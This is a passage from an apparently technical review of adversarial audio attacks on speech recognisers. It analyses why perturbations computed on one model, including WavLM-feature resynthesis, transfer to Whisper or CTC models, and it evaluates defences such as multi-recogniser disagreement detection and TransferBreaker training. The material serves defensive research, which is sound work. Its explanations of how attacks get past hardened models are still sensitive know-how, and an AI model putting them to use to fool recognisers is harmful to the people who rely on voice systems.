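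Liao and colleagues also played the altered speech through a loudspeaker and re-recorded it on smartphones. The WER was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech treated the same way, which suggests that the attack does not depend on exact sample values. They do not name the recogniser in this test, so the result is not evidence for or against transfer to CTC models.

### What the controls cover

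Resynthesis without the attack gave a WER of only 6.6%. The ten volunteers got 5.47% of the words wrong in the altered speech, and they noticed no significant distortion in 92% of the 100 altered recordings they heard without the originals for comparison. People therefore understood the altered speech well, but the study has no human transcripts of the originals, so it is unclear whether the attack caused any of their errors.

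The 6.6% figure is less helpful for judging transfer because it appears to come from Whisper-small, and Liao and colleagues give no such figure for HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0. Baas and colleagues ran a similar check, also on Whisper. Their system passes speech through WavLM and a vocoder of the same type and also changes the speaker's voice, yet the WER of Whisper-base rose only from 5.96% to 7.36%.

CTC models trained on audiobooks may lose more accuracy from this processing than Whisper does. If resynthesis alone gave HuBERT a WER of 15%, for example, the attack would account for 25 of the 40 points.

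A second missing control is a random change to the features, of the same size as δ and passed through the same vocoder. It would serve the same purpose as the random-noise control for waveform attacks.

### A shared weakness or a related encoder?

Liao and colleagues conclude that the attack reveals "vulnerabilities shared across different ASR architectures". The main argument for this is that only Whisper-small guided the attack, but the changes that fooled it also fooled two models that differ from it in input, output rule and kind of training.

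WavLM is the difficult case because it is a self-supervised encoder like those inside the CTC models. Its Large version has 24 Transformer layers and 317 million parameters, the same as wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large. *WavLM* (2021), the paper that introduced the encoder, reports that the labels for training the Large version came from clustering the internal vectors of HuBERT Base, so WavLM Large learned to sort sounds into groups derived from HuBERT.

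A direction that matters in WavLM's features may also matter in those of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Whisper's gradient would then only be selecting among changes that the CTC models were already sensitive to. There is evidence that these encoders share weaknesses. Noise that Olivier and colleagues computed on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also worked on a recogniser built on WavLM-Base, with success rates of 100% for untargeted attacks and 21.7% for targeted ones.

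Other results fit this explanation less well. If being related to WavLM decided the outcome, the attack should have degraded HuBERT more than wav2vec 2.0, but it degraded HuBERT slightly less. Whisper-large has no self-supervised pretraining and still had a higher WER than either CTC model, though it is also the model most closely related to the source. And when Olivier and Raj attacked the features of wav2vec 2.0 Base, the noise barely affected wav2vec 2.0 Large, so attacks do not always transfer between related encoders. That attack is only loosely comparable because it used waveform noise and was not guided by a recogniser.

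The lack of a comparable noise budget is also a problem, because a change that is small in WavLM's features could be large in HuBERT's. Quality scores and human transcripts limit how much a listener notices, but not how much the target model's features change. Researchers could check this by running the original and altered recordings through each target's encoder and comparing the change in features with the change that PGD noise causes.

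Three experiments would separate the explanations. The table gives the WER to expect on a CTC model if only one explanation were true.

| Experiment | Whisper and CTC models share a weakness | WavLM is the common element | Resynthesis alone causes the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| resynthesis without an attack, on HuBERT | low | low | high |
| full attack, on a CTC model without self-supervised pretraining | high | low | probably high |
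| full attack with a spectrogram in place of WavLM's features, on HuBERT | high | low | depends on the vocoder |

Researchers could test the middle row with the wav2vec 2.0 models that Olivier and colleagues trained from scratch, after subtracting the models' higher clean WER. The last row is also practical to test, since vocoders normally work from spectrograms and Baas and colleagues adapted theirs to accept WavLM's features. The results could well be mixed, because more than one of the explanations can be true.

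Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they used one encoder and one vocoder and that other choices might change the results. Testing a source other than Whisper would also be informative. If the same method worked just as well on HuBERT, guided by a small LibriSpeech recogniser, that would show that the results do not depend on anything specific to Whisper.

### Adding WavLM to ordinary noise

Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, also used WavLM to improve transfer, but they kept the noise in the waveform. Their source model was DeepSpeech 2, a CTC model, and their targets were Whisper-large-v3 and two commercial services. They took three existing targeted attacks and added one term to each objective:

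$$\mathcal{L}_{AR}=1-\cos\bigl(E(x+\delta),\,E(x_t)\bigr)$$

Here x_t is a recording of someone speaking the target sentence, and E is a layer of WavLM. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. The noise therefore has to fool DeepSpeech 2 and also make the perturbed recording's WavLM features resemble those of the spoken target.

The researchers tested 200 LibriSpeech recordings and counted errors against the words actually spoken, so the results measure untargeted success. In each pair of figures, the first is the value without the WavLM term and the second is the value with it.

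| Attack on DeepSpeech 2 | SNR | WER on Whisper-large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.8 → 8.8 dB | 51.4% → 77.1% |
| Yakura-Sakuma, built to survive playback | 7.6 → 8.1 dB | 59.7% → 78.0% |
| FAAG, a faster method | 15.0 → 13.1 dB | 31.4% → 63.6% |

On the commercial services, the term raised WER by 15 to 31 points. The Carlini-Wagner row is the clearest evidence, because WER rose by 26 points while the noise level stayed the same. FAAG's WER rose more, but its noise energy also increased by about 56%, and its NISQA score fell from 2.71 to 1.92.

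Even without the WavLM term, noise from a CTC model severely degraded a large Whisper model's transcription. So Whisper models do not always resist noise made on CTC models the way Whisper-small resisted Xie and colleagues' noise. But Jin and colleagues used far louder noise. At 8.8 dB it has 13 times the energy of noise at 20 dB, and five of their six versions would have failed Liao and colleagues' quality cut-off.

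Loudness alone probably does not explain the errors. Jin and colleagues did not include a random-noise control, but in Olivier and Raj's tests, white noise as loud as the speech gave the original Whisper-large a WER of 32.6%. The Carlini-Wagner noise caused more errors with about an eighth of that energy relative to the speech.

But white noise is an imperfect control for this attack. Noise this loud, computed to produce a sentence, may contain something like a faint second voice, which would cause errors in any recogniser. The WavLM term encourages this because it rewards noise that makes the recording sound like a person speaking the target sentence. Researchers could test for this effect by mixing the target recording into the speech at the same SNR. If that caused as many errors as the attack, the attack's gain over white noise would come from overlapping speech rather than from a weakness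 the models share.

If the gain does not come from overlapping speech, WavLM's similarity to the CTC models seems less important. WavLM's features helped the attack on Whisper-large-v3, even though that model has no self-supervised pretraining. The features may represent speech in a way that helps attacks on any good recogniser.

### Which level of representation transfers?

Jin and colleagues also compared layers of WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, using the Carlini-Wagner attack with Whisper as the target. Transfer improved most with the lower layers, which are nearest the audio, and the benefit shrank with depth. They conclude that low-level patterns such as the spectral envelope (the broad shape of the sound's spectrum) are much the same for all recognisers, while higher layers depend on how each model was trained. Liao and colleagues, by contrast, credit their success to "higher-level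 acoustic and phonetic information".

The two findings can both be true because they come from different comparisons. Liao and colleagues compared encoder features with raw waveform samples and did not compare layers. Jin and colleagues compared layers within an encoder, and even the lowest of these is a step above the waveform. Both results would follow if features from an encoder's lower layers transferred better than either raw samples or the more abstract features from higher layers.

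Liao and colleagues may even have worked at the level that Jin and colleagues recommend. They do not state which WavLM layer they used, but they cite the voice converter of Baas and colleagues, which uses features from layer 6 of 24. Baas and colleagues first tried layers near the top, but the vocoder reproduced pitch and energy less well from those. If Liao and colleagues used a similar layer to Baas and colleagues, their "higher-level" features came from the lower part of the encoder.

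The explanations still differ, and neither study measured whether the useful features were spectral or phonetic. Jin and colleagues' ranking of layers might also have a simpler cause. Lower layers keep more detail about the sound, so matching them could put more of the target speaker's voice into the noise.

A direct test would be to run the resynthesis attack from several WavLM layers, with a vocoder trained for each, and transcribe the resulting audio with the same CTC models. Each layer would need a control resynthesized without an attack, since speech rebuilt from the upper layers may cause more errors by itself.

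## Which differences in input, decoding and training explain the results?

A perturbation made on one recogniser also works on another when it raises the loss of both. A short calculation shows that this would almost never happen between unrelated models. It is harder to explain what related models have in common that makes transfer possible, and most proposed answers have little evidence behind them.

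### The angle between two gradients

A recording with n samples is a point in a space of n dimensions, and a model's gradient at that point is the direction in which a small change raises its loss fastest. Nafez and colleagues analyse transfer with a first-order approximation, which treats the loss near the clean recording as a straight slope:

$$\mathcal{L}_t(x+\delta,y)-\mathcal{L}_t(x,y)\approx g_t\cdot\delta$$

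Here ℒ_t is the target model's loss and g_t is its gradient. The attacker knows only the source model's gradient and moves a distance ε along it. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, the target's loss rises by about

$$\epsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta$$

A white-box attack has a cosine of 1. At 0 the perturbation does nothing, and below 0 it lowers the target's loss.

Ten seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second is a list of 160,000 numbers. Two random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√160,000, or 0.0025. Noise from an unrelated model would therefore work no better than random noise. It would have about 1/400 of the effect of a white-box attack of the same size, and half the time it would help the target model.

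With a cosine of 0.0025, the noise needs 400 times the amplitude, or 52 dB more, to have the same effect. If a white-box attack works at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, unrelated noise would have to be at −12 dB, with 16 times the energy of the speech. A cosine of 0.1, which is still an angle of 84 degrees, reduces the shortfall to 20 dB. So a weak resemblance between two models can be enough for an untargeted attack.

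If the two models' gradients lay in the same 1,600-dimensional subspace, for instance because both models discard most of the detail in the sound, chance alone would give a typical cosine similarity of 0.025. Nobody seems to have measured the angle between the gradients of a CTC model and Whisper.

Two factors in the formula depend on the target: its own sensitivity, ‖g_t‖, which a white-box attack tests, and its similarity to the source, cos θ.

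### Where the approximation fails

Nafez and colleagues argue that noise at 27 dB is small enough for first-order effects to dominate, and cite earlier work which found that such effects can explain much of adversarial vulnerability. They did not check whether first-order effects dominate in their own recognisers. They also ran PGD for 50 steps, though it would need only one if the loss were linear.

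Two of the attacks that Liao and colleagues ran on Whisper-small suggest that the gradient changes over short distances. MI-FGSM follows the gradient with momentum, and VMI-FGSM also corrects each step with gradients sampled nearby. The two were about equally strong on Whisper-small, but on four versions of it that had gone through adversarial training, MI-FGSM gave WERs of 16 to 17% and VMI-FGSM gave 30 to 39%. Part of the plain gradient apparently reflects irregularities specific to one set of weights, and averaging over nearby points removes some of them. All the targets had the same architecture, though, so the comparison does not show how much averaging would help attacks transfer between Whisper and a CTC model.

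The loss can also rise without changing any words in the transcript, and then one more small step can change several. The slope of the loss is even less informative for targeted attacks, because they must produce one exact sentence and a good initial direction does not guarantee that.

### Raw waveform or log-mel spectrogram

Xie and colleagues suggest that their noise failed on Whisper partly because Whisper takes a log-mel spectrogram as input. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw waveform, so a perturbation against them could exploit detail that the spectrogram discards.

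The attacker changes the waveform whether the target is wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper, but a fixed formula converts the waveform into a spectrogram for Whisper. Ten seconds of audio contain 160,000 samples, while the spectrogram has 80,000 values, arranged in 1,000 columns of 80. To first order, at least half of the independent directions in the waveform therefore leave the spectrogram unchanged. If a wav2vec 2.0 perturbation spread its energy evenly over all directions, its cosine similarity with Whisper's gradient would be at most √½, or about 0.7. This reduction is mild, but it could be much larger if raw-waveform models depend heavily on the detail that the spectrogram discards. Nobody has measured this.

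The 2022 results count against differences in input as the main cause. Untargeted noise made on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which take the raw waveform, ruined the transcripts of Speech2Text and the SpeechBrain Transformer, which take log-mel features. Targeted noise made on pretrained wav2vec 2.0 models failed on the wav2vec 2.0 models that Olivier and colleagues trained from scratch, even though both groups take the raw waveform.

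The experiments by Abdullah and colleagues on digit recognisers also do not show whether a difference in input type between source and target reduces transfer. Fixed spectral features reduced transfer in those experiments, but the source and target in each pair had the same type of input. A proper test would require training one network on waveforms and an otherwise identical one on spectrograms, then testing each on perturbations made for the other.

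### Letters or subword tokens

The CTC models in these experiments mostly have vocabularies of about 30 characters, while Whisper's has more than 50,000 subwords, a difference Xie and colleagues also mention. Noise that changes the predicted letter for a frame has no exact counterpart in a model that outputs subwords.

Yet the noise that ruined transcription by Speech2Text and the SpeechBrain Transformer also came from models that output letters. A shared vocabulary does not guarantee transfer either. In the 2022 tests by Olivier and Raj, the Transformer CTC model and the recurrent encoder-decoder model used the same 5,000 subwords, but untargeted noise generated with the first harmed the second no more than unrelated noise would be expected to.

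Vocabulary probably matters more for targeted attacks, as it did in Abdullah and colleagues' digit recogniser. No one has isolated this effect in a full-size model, but a simple experiment could do so by putting a letter output and a subword output on the same encoder and testing whether adversarial examples made against one also fool the other.

### A different decoder on the same encoder

Decoding is the only proposed cause that has been tested with almost everything else held constant. Olivier and Raj's recurrent CTC model and recurrent encoder-decoder model share every encoder weight, and untargeted noise computed through the CTC output raised the encoder-decoder model's word error rate above 100%. Changing the decoder alone therefore does not stop an untargeted attack from transferring.

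The chain rule suggests why. A model's gradient with respect to the sound is

$$g=J^{\top}v$$

where v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder's vectors, and J describes how those vectors respond to each sample. In the shared-encoder pair, J is the same for both models and only v differs.

Suppose an encoder has two outputs, and the first responds ten times as strongly to the sound as the second. Let v be (1, 1) for the CTC layer and (1, −1) for the decoder, which are perpendicular. Multiplying by J gives gradients of (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. The two perturbations are therefore almost the same, because both mainly change the encoder's most sensitive output. Whether real encoders behave like this is unknown, but it would explain the result.

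The example also suggests why the targeted attack failed on the same pair. The second output has to go up for the CTC layer and down for the decoder. A targeted attack has to get both outputs right, while an untargeted attack can ignore the second because a large change in the first causes enough damage.

The two output rules also require different things from the encoder's vectors. The CTC layer can output the target sentence even from an unnatural alignment. The Carlini-Wagner attack optimizes for quiet noise, so nothing in the attack pushes the vectors to be more speech-like than CTC requires. The decoder has to find the right frames through attention, begin with the right token and stop in the right place, so vectors that produce the target sentence through CTC may not produce it through the decoder. The noise was probably too quiet for this model as well.

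A different objective might transfer better. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes an attack on language models that take sound as input. The attack adjusts the noise until the encoder's vector for each frame points in the same direction as the corresponding vector for a target recording, without computing a gradient through the decoder. If the vectors matched exactly in both direction and length, any decoder using that encoder would treat the noisy recording as the target. Trying this attack on the shared-encoder pair would show whether the targeted failure came from the decoder or from the CTC objective.

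One important limit of the pair is that the SpeechBrain encoder was trained on both a CTC loss and the decoder's loss, whereas Whisper's encoder was trained only through its decoder. Noise made to attack a CTC model may therefore affect the SpeechBrain encoder more easily than Whisper's.

### Can the decoder repair the damage?

Xie and colleagues explain Whisper's resistance mainly by its decoder's language prior, which is its learned estimate of which words are likely to follow others. If three seconds of speech are distorted, the decoder might still fill in the right words from the rest of the sentence.

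The SpeechBrain Transformer and Speech2Text also have autoregressive decoders, but the 2022 noise still ruined their transcripts. Whisper was trained on far more text than either, so its prior may be stronger. However, a decoder with a strong prior relies less on the sound, so it can also output plausible words that nobody said.

The language prior can explain the results only if the noise disturbs the output of Whisper's encoder, which nobody has shown. One could test this by freezing the encoder of Whisper-small, training a CTC output layer on top of it, and playing it Xie and colleagues' recordings. If the CTC layer made many errors in the noisy three seconds while the original decoder made none, the decoder would be repairing the damage. If both transcribed the words correctly, the noise would not have disturbed the encoder's output, and the language prior would be irrelevant.

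### Thirty seconds of context

Xie and colleagues also propose that Whisper's 30-second window helps it, because the encoder can use clean speech on both sides of the noise. But most LibriSpeech recordings are much shorter than 30 seconds, and the Transformers in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also use the whole recording, including the clean speech on both sides of the noise.

CTC models may benefit from context too. When Xie and colleagues lengthened the clean stretch before the noise from one second to four, wav2vec 2.0's WER under PGD fell from 17.0% to 12.2%. They attribute part of this fall to the additional context. The recordings in the four-second test were also longer, so the noise covered a smaller share of the words, and the figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

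Whisper might still use the same context better. Researchers could test this by cutting away everything except the noisy three seconds and comparing how much each model's WER on that window rises.

### Training data and pretraining

Self-supervised pretraining is the best-supported cause, but only for targeted attacks between CTC models. Olivier and colleagues propose that it gives models overlapping features, which in this report's terms would raise cos θ.

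The amount of pretraining speech also matters. For four of five targets, a wav2vec 2.0 Large model pretrained on 60,000 hours was a better source than the same network pretrained on 960 hours, by 13 to 22 points of character-level success. Two of those four targets were Data2Vec models trained on only 960 hours, so the advantage cannot come only from the source and target being trained on the same large collection.

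Nafez and colleagues measured more cleanly how fine-tuning data and chance affect similarity. They trained models to resist transferred attacks, then attacked each one with noise from three sources: the model itself, a copy trained on the same data with a different random seed, and a copy trained on audiobooks instead of Common Voice. All the copies started from the same public weights. The table shows the WER of the defended model.

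| Defended model | Noise from the model itself | Noise from a copy with another seed | Noise from a copy trained on audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Polish | 57.5% | 48.6% | 44.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR, Polish | 54.5% | 45.2% | 40.7% |
| Whisper-medium, Portuguese | 58.3% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR, Portuguese | 61.0% | 53.4% | 48.9% |

Changing only the seed lowered the attack's success by about 8 to 9 points, and changing the recordings lowered it by another 4 to 5. Random variation in training mattered more than the choice of data, at least for models with the same starting point. The drops were nearly the same for Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, so these results give no sign that models of one kind diverge from each other faster than models of the other.

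Xie and colleagues suggest another training effect to explain Whisper's resistance to CTC noise. They think learning from so much transcribed speech makes Whisper's vectors more robust to local distortion than self-supervised learning would. Olivier and Raj's white-box tests give this little support, because untargeted attacks did about as much damage to Whisper-small as to a similar model trained only on LibriSpeech.

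A white-box test mainly measures how sensitive a model is to attack, rather than how similar it is to other models. Two models can be equally easy to fool and still have gradients that point in different directions. Whisper's varied training data could therefore protect it from noise made on CTC models by making it unlike models trained on audiobooks, without making it more robust. Gao and colleagues found that noise made on a Speech2Text model affected Whisper less than it affected another Speech2Text model. This supports the idea only indirectly, because the Speech2Text models also share a design, which could explain the result.

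### Depth and hidden gradients

Olivier and Raj compared seven recognisers and found encoder-decoder models harder to attack directly than encoders with CTC output. They suggest depth may be the reason. A gradient must pass back through every layer, and in a deep network it can become too weak or erratic to guide an attack, even if a small change to the audio would fool the model.

The results for the Transformer models support this explanation. PGD did less damage to the encoder-decoder model than to its encoder alone, but the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works better when gradients are poor, fooled both on every recording and needed only 3 dB more noise for the encoder-decoder model. The results for the recurrent models fit less well. These models were easier than the Transformers to attack with PGD but harder to attack with Carlini-Wagner, and Olivier and Raj do not explain why.

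Hidden gradients would protect a model only from attacks that use them. Transferred noise comes from another model, so it can still work on a target whose own gradients are useless. Whisper's depth might make it a poor source of transferable noise, but it does not explain why Whisper-small resisted noise from wav2vec 2.0.

It does not explain the failures in the other direction well either. Whisper-small's gradients were good enough for Liao and colleagues to find noise that fooled it, but most of that noise failed on CTC models.

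### The same WER from different errors

Decoding may matter less for whether an attack transfers than for what the errors look like afterwards. Nafez and colleagues describe two patterns.

When noise corrupts the vectors that Whisper's decoder receives, the decoder continues from its own earlier mistakes. It may repeat a phrase in a loop or write fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a credit for volunteer subtitlers, followed by thanks for watching. Such text is common in captions from the internet, where Whisper's training data came from.

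A CTC model has no such feedback, so one mistake does not set off others. It labels every frame, which limits a ten-second recording at 50 frames per second to 500 characters. Nafez and colleagues found mostly substitutions and deletions, along with words broken into pieces. The Polish phrase "zbiory byty obfite" came out as "z biory ble o bfte". With three substitutions and two insertions against three words, the WER is 167%, but correcting the 18-character phrase takes only six character edits.

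Equal WERs can therefore describe very different transcripts. Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen light":

| Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| tern of tha kichen lite | 5 substitutions | 100% |
| thank you for watching today | 5 substitutions | 100% |
| turn off the kitchen light turn off the kitchen light | 5 insertions | 100% |

A person can guess the command from the first transcript and read it twice in the third. The second is the most harmful because the words are missing and nothing looks wrong. A program that searches the transcripts for "kitchen" would find it only in the third.

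The two kinds of model differ less sharply than this suggests. Nafez and colleagues say that both of Whisper's failures produce unlimited insertions, but their subtitle example contains none. It replaces ten words with seven others, giving seven substitutions, three deletions and a WER of 100%. The highest WER in their main experiment, 171%, came from MMS-1B, a CTC model.

The average error rates do not distinguish the two kinds of model either. On Polish, fine-tuned Whisper-medium had a WER of 86.7% and a CER of 46.0% under attack, while fine-tuned XLSR had 86.2% and 46.2%. If Whisper mostly wrote unrelated text and XLSR mostly misspelled words, Whisper's CER should be clearly higher. That description is based on example transcripts, and separate counts of substitutions, deletions and insertions would show how typical those examples are.

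Nafez and colleagues also found that, among models they had trained on attacked Polish recordings, CER tended to be higher in those whose encoder vectors the noise had moved further. But when they trained models to keep the vectors in place, the benefit varied. In XLSR, a first-order estimate of the squared distance the vectors moved fell by about 90%, while WER under attack fell only from 26.5% to 24.8%. In Whisper-medium, this estimate fell by two-thirds and WER fell from 28.4% to 24.2%. The distance evidently explains only part of the errors, and the direction must matter too, as in the two-output example.

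### Training one encoder with both losses

*Hear No Evil* (2022) compares CTC and attention decoding on one architecture, which removes most of the differences between wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. The researchers fine-tuned a public model with a Conformer encoder (a Transformer with added convolutions), a CTC output and an attention decoder. Both outputs used the same 5,000 subwords. The researchers varied the weight of the two losses in training and ran a white-box targeted attack on about 1,000 Common Voice recordings, with nonsense Latin sentences as targets.

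The table gives the WER against the target sentence, so a higher figure means a more robust model. In the models trained with both losses, the two losses had equal weight.

| Losses in training | Output in use | After 500 attack steps | After 2,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | CTC | 37.5% | 7.1% |
| attention | attention | 93.4% | 49.8% |
| both | both together | 61.6% | 20.4% |
| both | attention | 99.95% | 63.3% |

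The CTC output was by far the easier to manipulate. Attackers could control the result through it even when the model combined both outputs. The most robust of these four models was trained with both losses and then used without its CTC output. Adding a third task, accent classification, raised the figure after 2,000 steps to 67.0%.

*Hear No Evil* attributes CTC's weakness to its "peaky" output. CTC models tend to put nearly all the probability of a letter or subword on one or two frames and label the rest blank, which may let an attacker create very confident wrong labels. The experiment did not test this explanation.

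Slow optimisation could explain part of the gap. For the model trained and used with attention alone, the WER against the target was still falling, from 57.6% to 49.8% over the last 500 steps, so a longer attack would have brought its WER closer to the CTC model's. Hidden gradients may therefore also contribute to the gap.

These attacks were all white-box, so the study does not measure transfer. It does make the failure of targeted attacks on the shared-encoder pair less surprising, because training with both losses made targeted attacks through the decoder harder, and the shared encoder had also been trained with both. The same models would suit a transfer experiment well. Playing noise computed on the CTC-only model to the attention-only model would test transfer between kinds of decoding while keeping the encoder design, vocabulary and training recordings the same.

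### How well the evidence supports each cause

In the table, "tested in isolation" means that researchers changed essentially one thing, even if they did so in only one pair of models.

| Proposed cause | Most relevant evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining allows targeted transfer between CTC models | one architecture with and without pretraining, though accuracy also differed | tested in isolation |
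| More pretraining speech makes a better source | one network pretrained on 960 or 60,000 hours | tested in isolation |
| Different seeds and fine-tuning data reduce transfer | copies of defended models | tested in isolation |
| A different decoder stops untargeted transfer | the shared-encoder pair, where it did not | tested in isolation, and false for that pair |
| CTC output is easier to steer in a white-box attack | *Hear No Evil* | tested in isolation |
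| Whisper's training data makes it unlike CTC models | smaller effect of Speech2Text noise on Whisper than on Speech2Text | supported indirectly |
| Depth hides useful gradients | different results from PGD and Carlini-Wagner on Transformers | supported indirectly, for white-box attacks only |
| Log-mel input blocks noise made for raw-waveform models | noise from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT ruined log-mel models | conjectured |
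| Subword output blocks noise made for letter output | the same noise ruined subword models | conjectured |
| Whisper's language prior repairs the damage | no measurement of its encoder under CTC noise | conjectured |
| Whisper's 30-second window helps it | CTC models had the same clean speech | conjectured |
| Contrastive pretraining makes a better source than cluster prediction | the ranking reversed between 2022 and 2026 | conjectured |

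## What can a defender conclude from weak or strong transfer?

When a perturbation fools one recogniser but not another, their transcripts of the same recording differ. A defender can run several recognisers on each recording and treat disagreement as a sign of an attack. This fails if the perturbation makes all of them produce the same wrong sentence, so the defender may also need to make the recognisers harder to fool.

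### Detection by disagreement

Zeng and colleagues built a detector of this kind in 2018. They took the idea from multiversion programming, in which developers independently write several programs from one specification and compare the outputs, because independent programs rarely share a flaw.

Their detector protects DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with up to three auxiliary recognisers: DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. It converts each transcript into a phonetic code so that words that sound alike match. It then scores how similar DeepSpeech 0.1.0's transcript is to each auxiliary's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier uses these scores to decide whether the recording is adversarial. In one example, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and DeepSpeech 0.1.0 outputs "a sight for sore eyes", while both commercial services transcribe the sentence correctly.

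The test used 2,400 clean LibriSpeech recordings and 2,400 targeted adversarial examples. With all three auxiliaries, the detector was 99.88% accurate, with about one false alarm and five missed attacks. Even with the closely related DeepSpeech 0.1.1 as the only auxiliary, accuracy was 99.56%. With Kaldi, accuracy fell below 80% because Kaldi made too many mistakes on clean speech.

The false alarm rate would probably be higher outside the laboratory, because the clean recordings were carefully read audiobooks, on which good recognisers nearly always agree. *HALAS* used disagreement between recognisers to find recordings that are naturally hard to transcribe, so a detector based on the same signal will also flag honest speakers with poor microphones or unfamiliar accents.

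Zeng and colleagues expected that attacks would one day transfer, so they simulated such attacks by replacing the similarity score of each fooled auxiliary recogniser with one from a clean recording. A detector trained only on real attacks caught 99.83% of the simulated attacks that fooled one auxiliary, but only 30 to 65% of those that fooled two. Training on simulated attacks that fooled two auxiliaries reduced the misses to about 2%, but raised false alarms to 3.5% of clean recordings. Training cannot help the detector catch an attack that fools every recogniser in the set.

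### Which recognisers to combine

The detector relies on target sentences not transferring. That was a safe assumption for DeepSpeech in 2018, but it is much less safe for a set of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Data2Vec. Olivier and colleagues got most self-supervised models of this kind to output at least half of the target words, so the models' transcripts could agree even when they are wrong.

Adding an accurate recogniser without self-supervised pretraining should restore most of the protection. The SpeechBrain Transformer, for example, is accurate on clean speech, and the same attack failed to make it output the target sentences. The attack also failed against M-CTC-Large, but that model makes so many mistakes on clean speech that it would cause the same problem as Kaldi. Whisper is another plausible choice, although nobody seems to have measured how often target sentences transfer to it from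 CTC models. A fine-tuned copy of the protected model would be a poor choice because perturbations transfer well between such copies.

The added recogniser can help detect an attack even if it transcribes the attacked recording incorrectly. The 2022 noise garbled the SpeechBrain Transformer's transcripts too, but a garbled transcript still differs from the target sentence. That difference is enough to alert the defender, though not to recover the original words.

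The method is less useful against untargeted attacks, because an attacker who only wants to prevent a recording from being transcribed succeeds when the system rejects it. Zeng and colleagues report detecting more than 90% of untargeted examples, but they made these by adding noise with four times the energy of the speech, not by computing a perturbation.

An attacker who knows which recognisers are in the set can also attack them all at once. Olivier and colleagues attacked wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together and reached a targeted success rate of about 87% on both. It is still an open question whether a single quiet perturbation can make a CTC model and Whisper output the same chosen sentence, and the value of a mixed set depends on the answer.

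### Training against the public model's perturbations

Nafez and colleagues published TransferBreaker in October 2026 as a defence for companies that fine-tune a public recogniser. It builds on adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model to transcribe perturbed recordings correctly. The standard version computes each perturbation on the model being trained. TransferBreaker changes this in three ways.

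The defender keeps a frozen copy of the public model, computes perturbations on it as an outside attacker would, and trains the private model on them. This training only has to shrink the part of the private model's gradient that lies along the directions an attacker can compute. That is easier than shrinking the whole gradient, which is the goal of standard adversarial fine-tuning.

A second term in the loss penalises the distance between the private encoder's output for the perturbed recording and the frozen encoder's output for the clean one. Using the private model's own clean output as the reference also helped, but less. For Whisper-medium in Polish, WER under transferred attack was 26.6% with the private model's own output and 24.2% with the frozen model's.

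An attacker who knows the defence can apply it to the public model using different data, then compute perturbations on the resulting model. To prepare for this, the defender computes about half of the training perturbations from a mix of the public and private models' gradients. The private model's share of the mix rises from 5% to 50% over ten steps of PGD.

The complete training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(f_t(x),y)+4\,\mathcal{L}(f_t(x+\delta),y)+\frac{2.5}{d}\,\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\|_2^2$$

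Here f_t is the private model, h_t and h_b are the outputs of the private and frozen encoders, and d is the number of values in each output. The three terms reward correct transcripts of clean speech, correct transcripts of perturbed speech, and encoder outputs that stay near the reference.

| Training | Clean WER | WER, noise from the public model | WER, defence-aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
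| ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% | not reported |
| standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% | 45.0% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% | 43.1% |

The defence works well against noise from the public model. The attack adds 76 points to the WER of an ordinary fine-tuned model and only 9 points to that of a protected one. But the protected model makes 2.5 more errors per 100 words of clean speech and takes much longer to train. For Whisper-medium, one pass over 30 hours of speech takes 5.2 hours with the defence, compared with 0.4 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

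Most of the benefit against this attack comes from the first change. On the nine combinations of model and language where Nafez and colleagues tested it alone, WER under attack averaged 27.3%, compared with 42.6% for standard adversarial fine-tuning and 28.4% for the full method. The mixed gradients slightly weaken protection against the public model's noise, but they are included to counter the defence-aware attacker. Against that attacker, WER averaged about 57% after training only on the frozen model's perturbations and 43% with the full method.

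The last column of the table covers only Polish and Portuguese, on three models. On those six combinations of language and model, TransferBreaker had a WER of 24.0% under noise from the public model, compared with 37.6% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. That advantage of nearly 14 points shrinks to 2 points once the attacker knows the defence. If the private weights leak, the advantage disappears, because the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other under white-box attack.

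Nafez and colleagues also tried seven other ways of computing noise on the public model, some designed to improve transfer. The strongest raised WER by at most 3.6 points over their standard attack, so the good results do not come from a weak test attack. But every attack was untargeted and added noise to the waveform.

### Changes that the training did not cover

Liao and colleagues show how much that last condition matters. They used recordings computed on the ordinary Whisper-small to attack versions of the model hardened by four kinds of adversarial training.

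| Attack computed on ordinary Whisper-small | WER, ordinary model | WER, hardened models |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% |
| resynthesised speech | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% |

The hardened models look almost immune when tested with PGD alone, but hardening reduced the effect of resynthesised speech by only 4 to 8 points. This attack changes a speech encoder's features instead of adding noise. The result was similar in Mandarin, where the character error rate fell from 72% to about 66%. Four defences that process the sound before recognition were not much better, with WERs between 57 and 79% on the English recordings.

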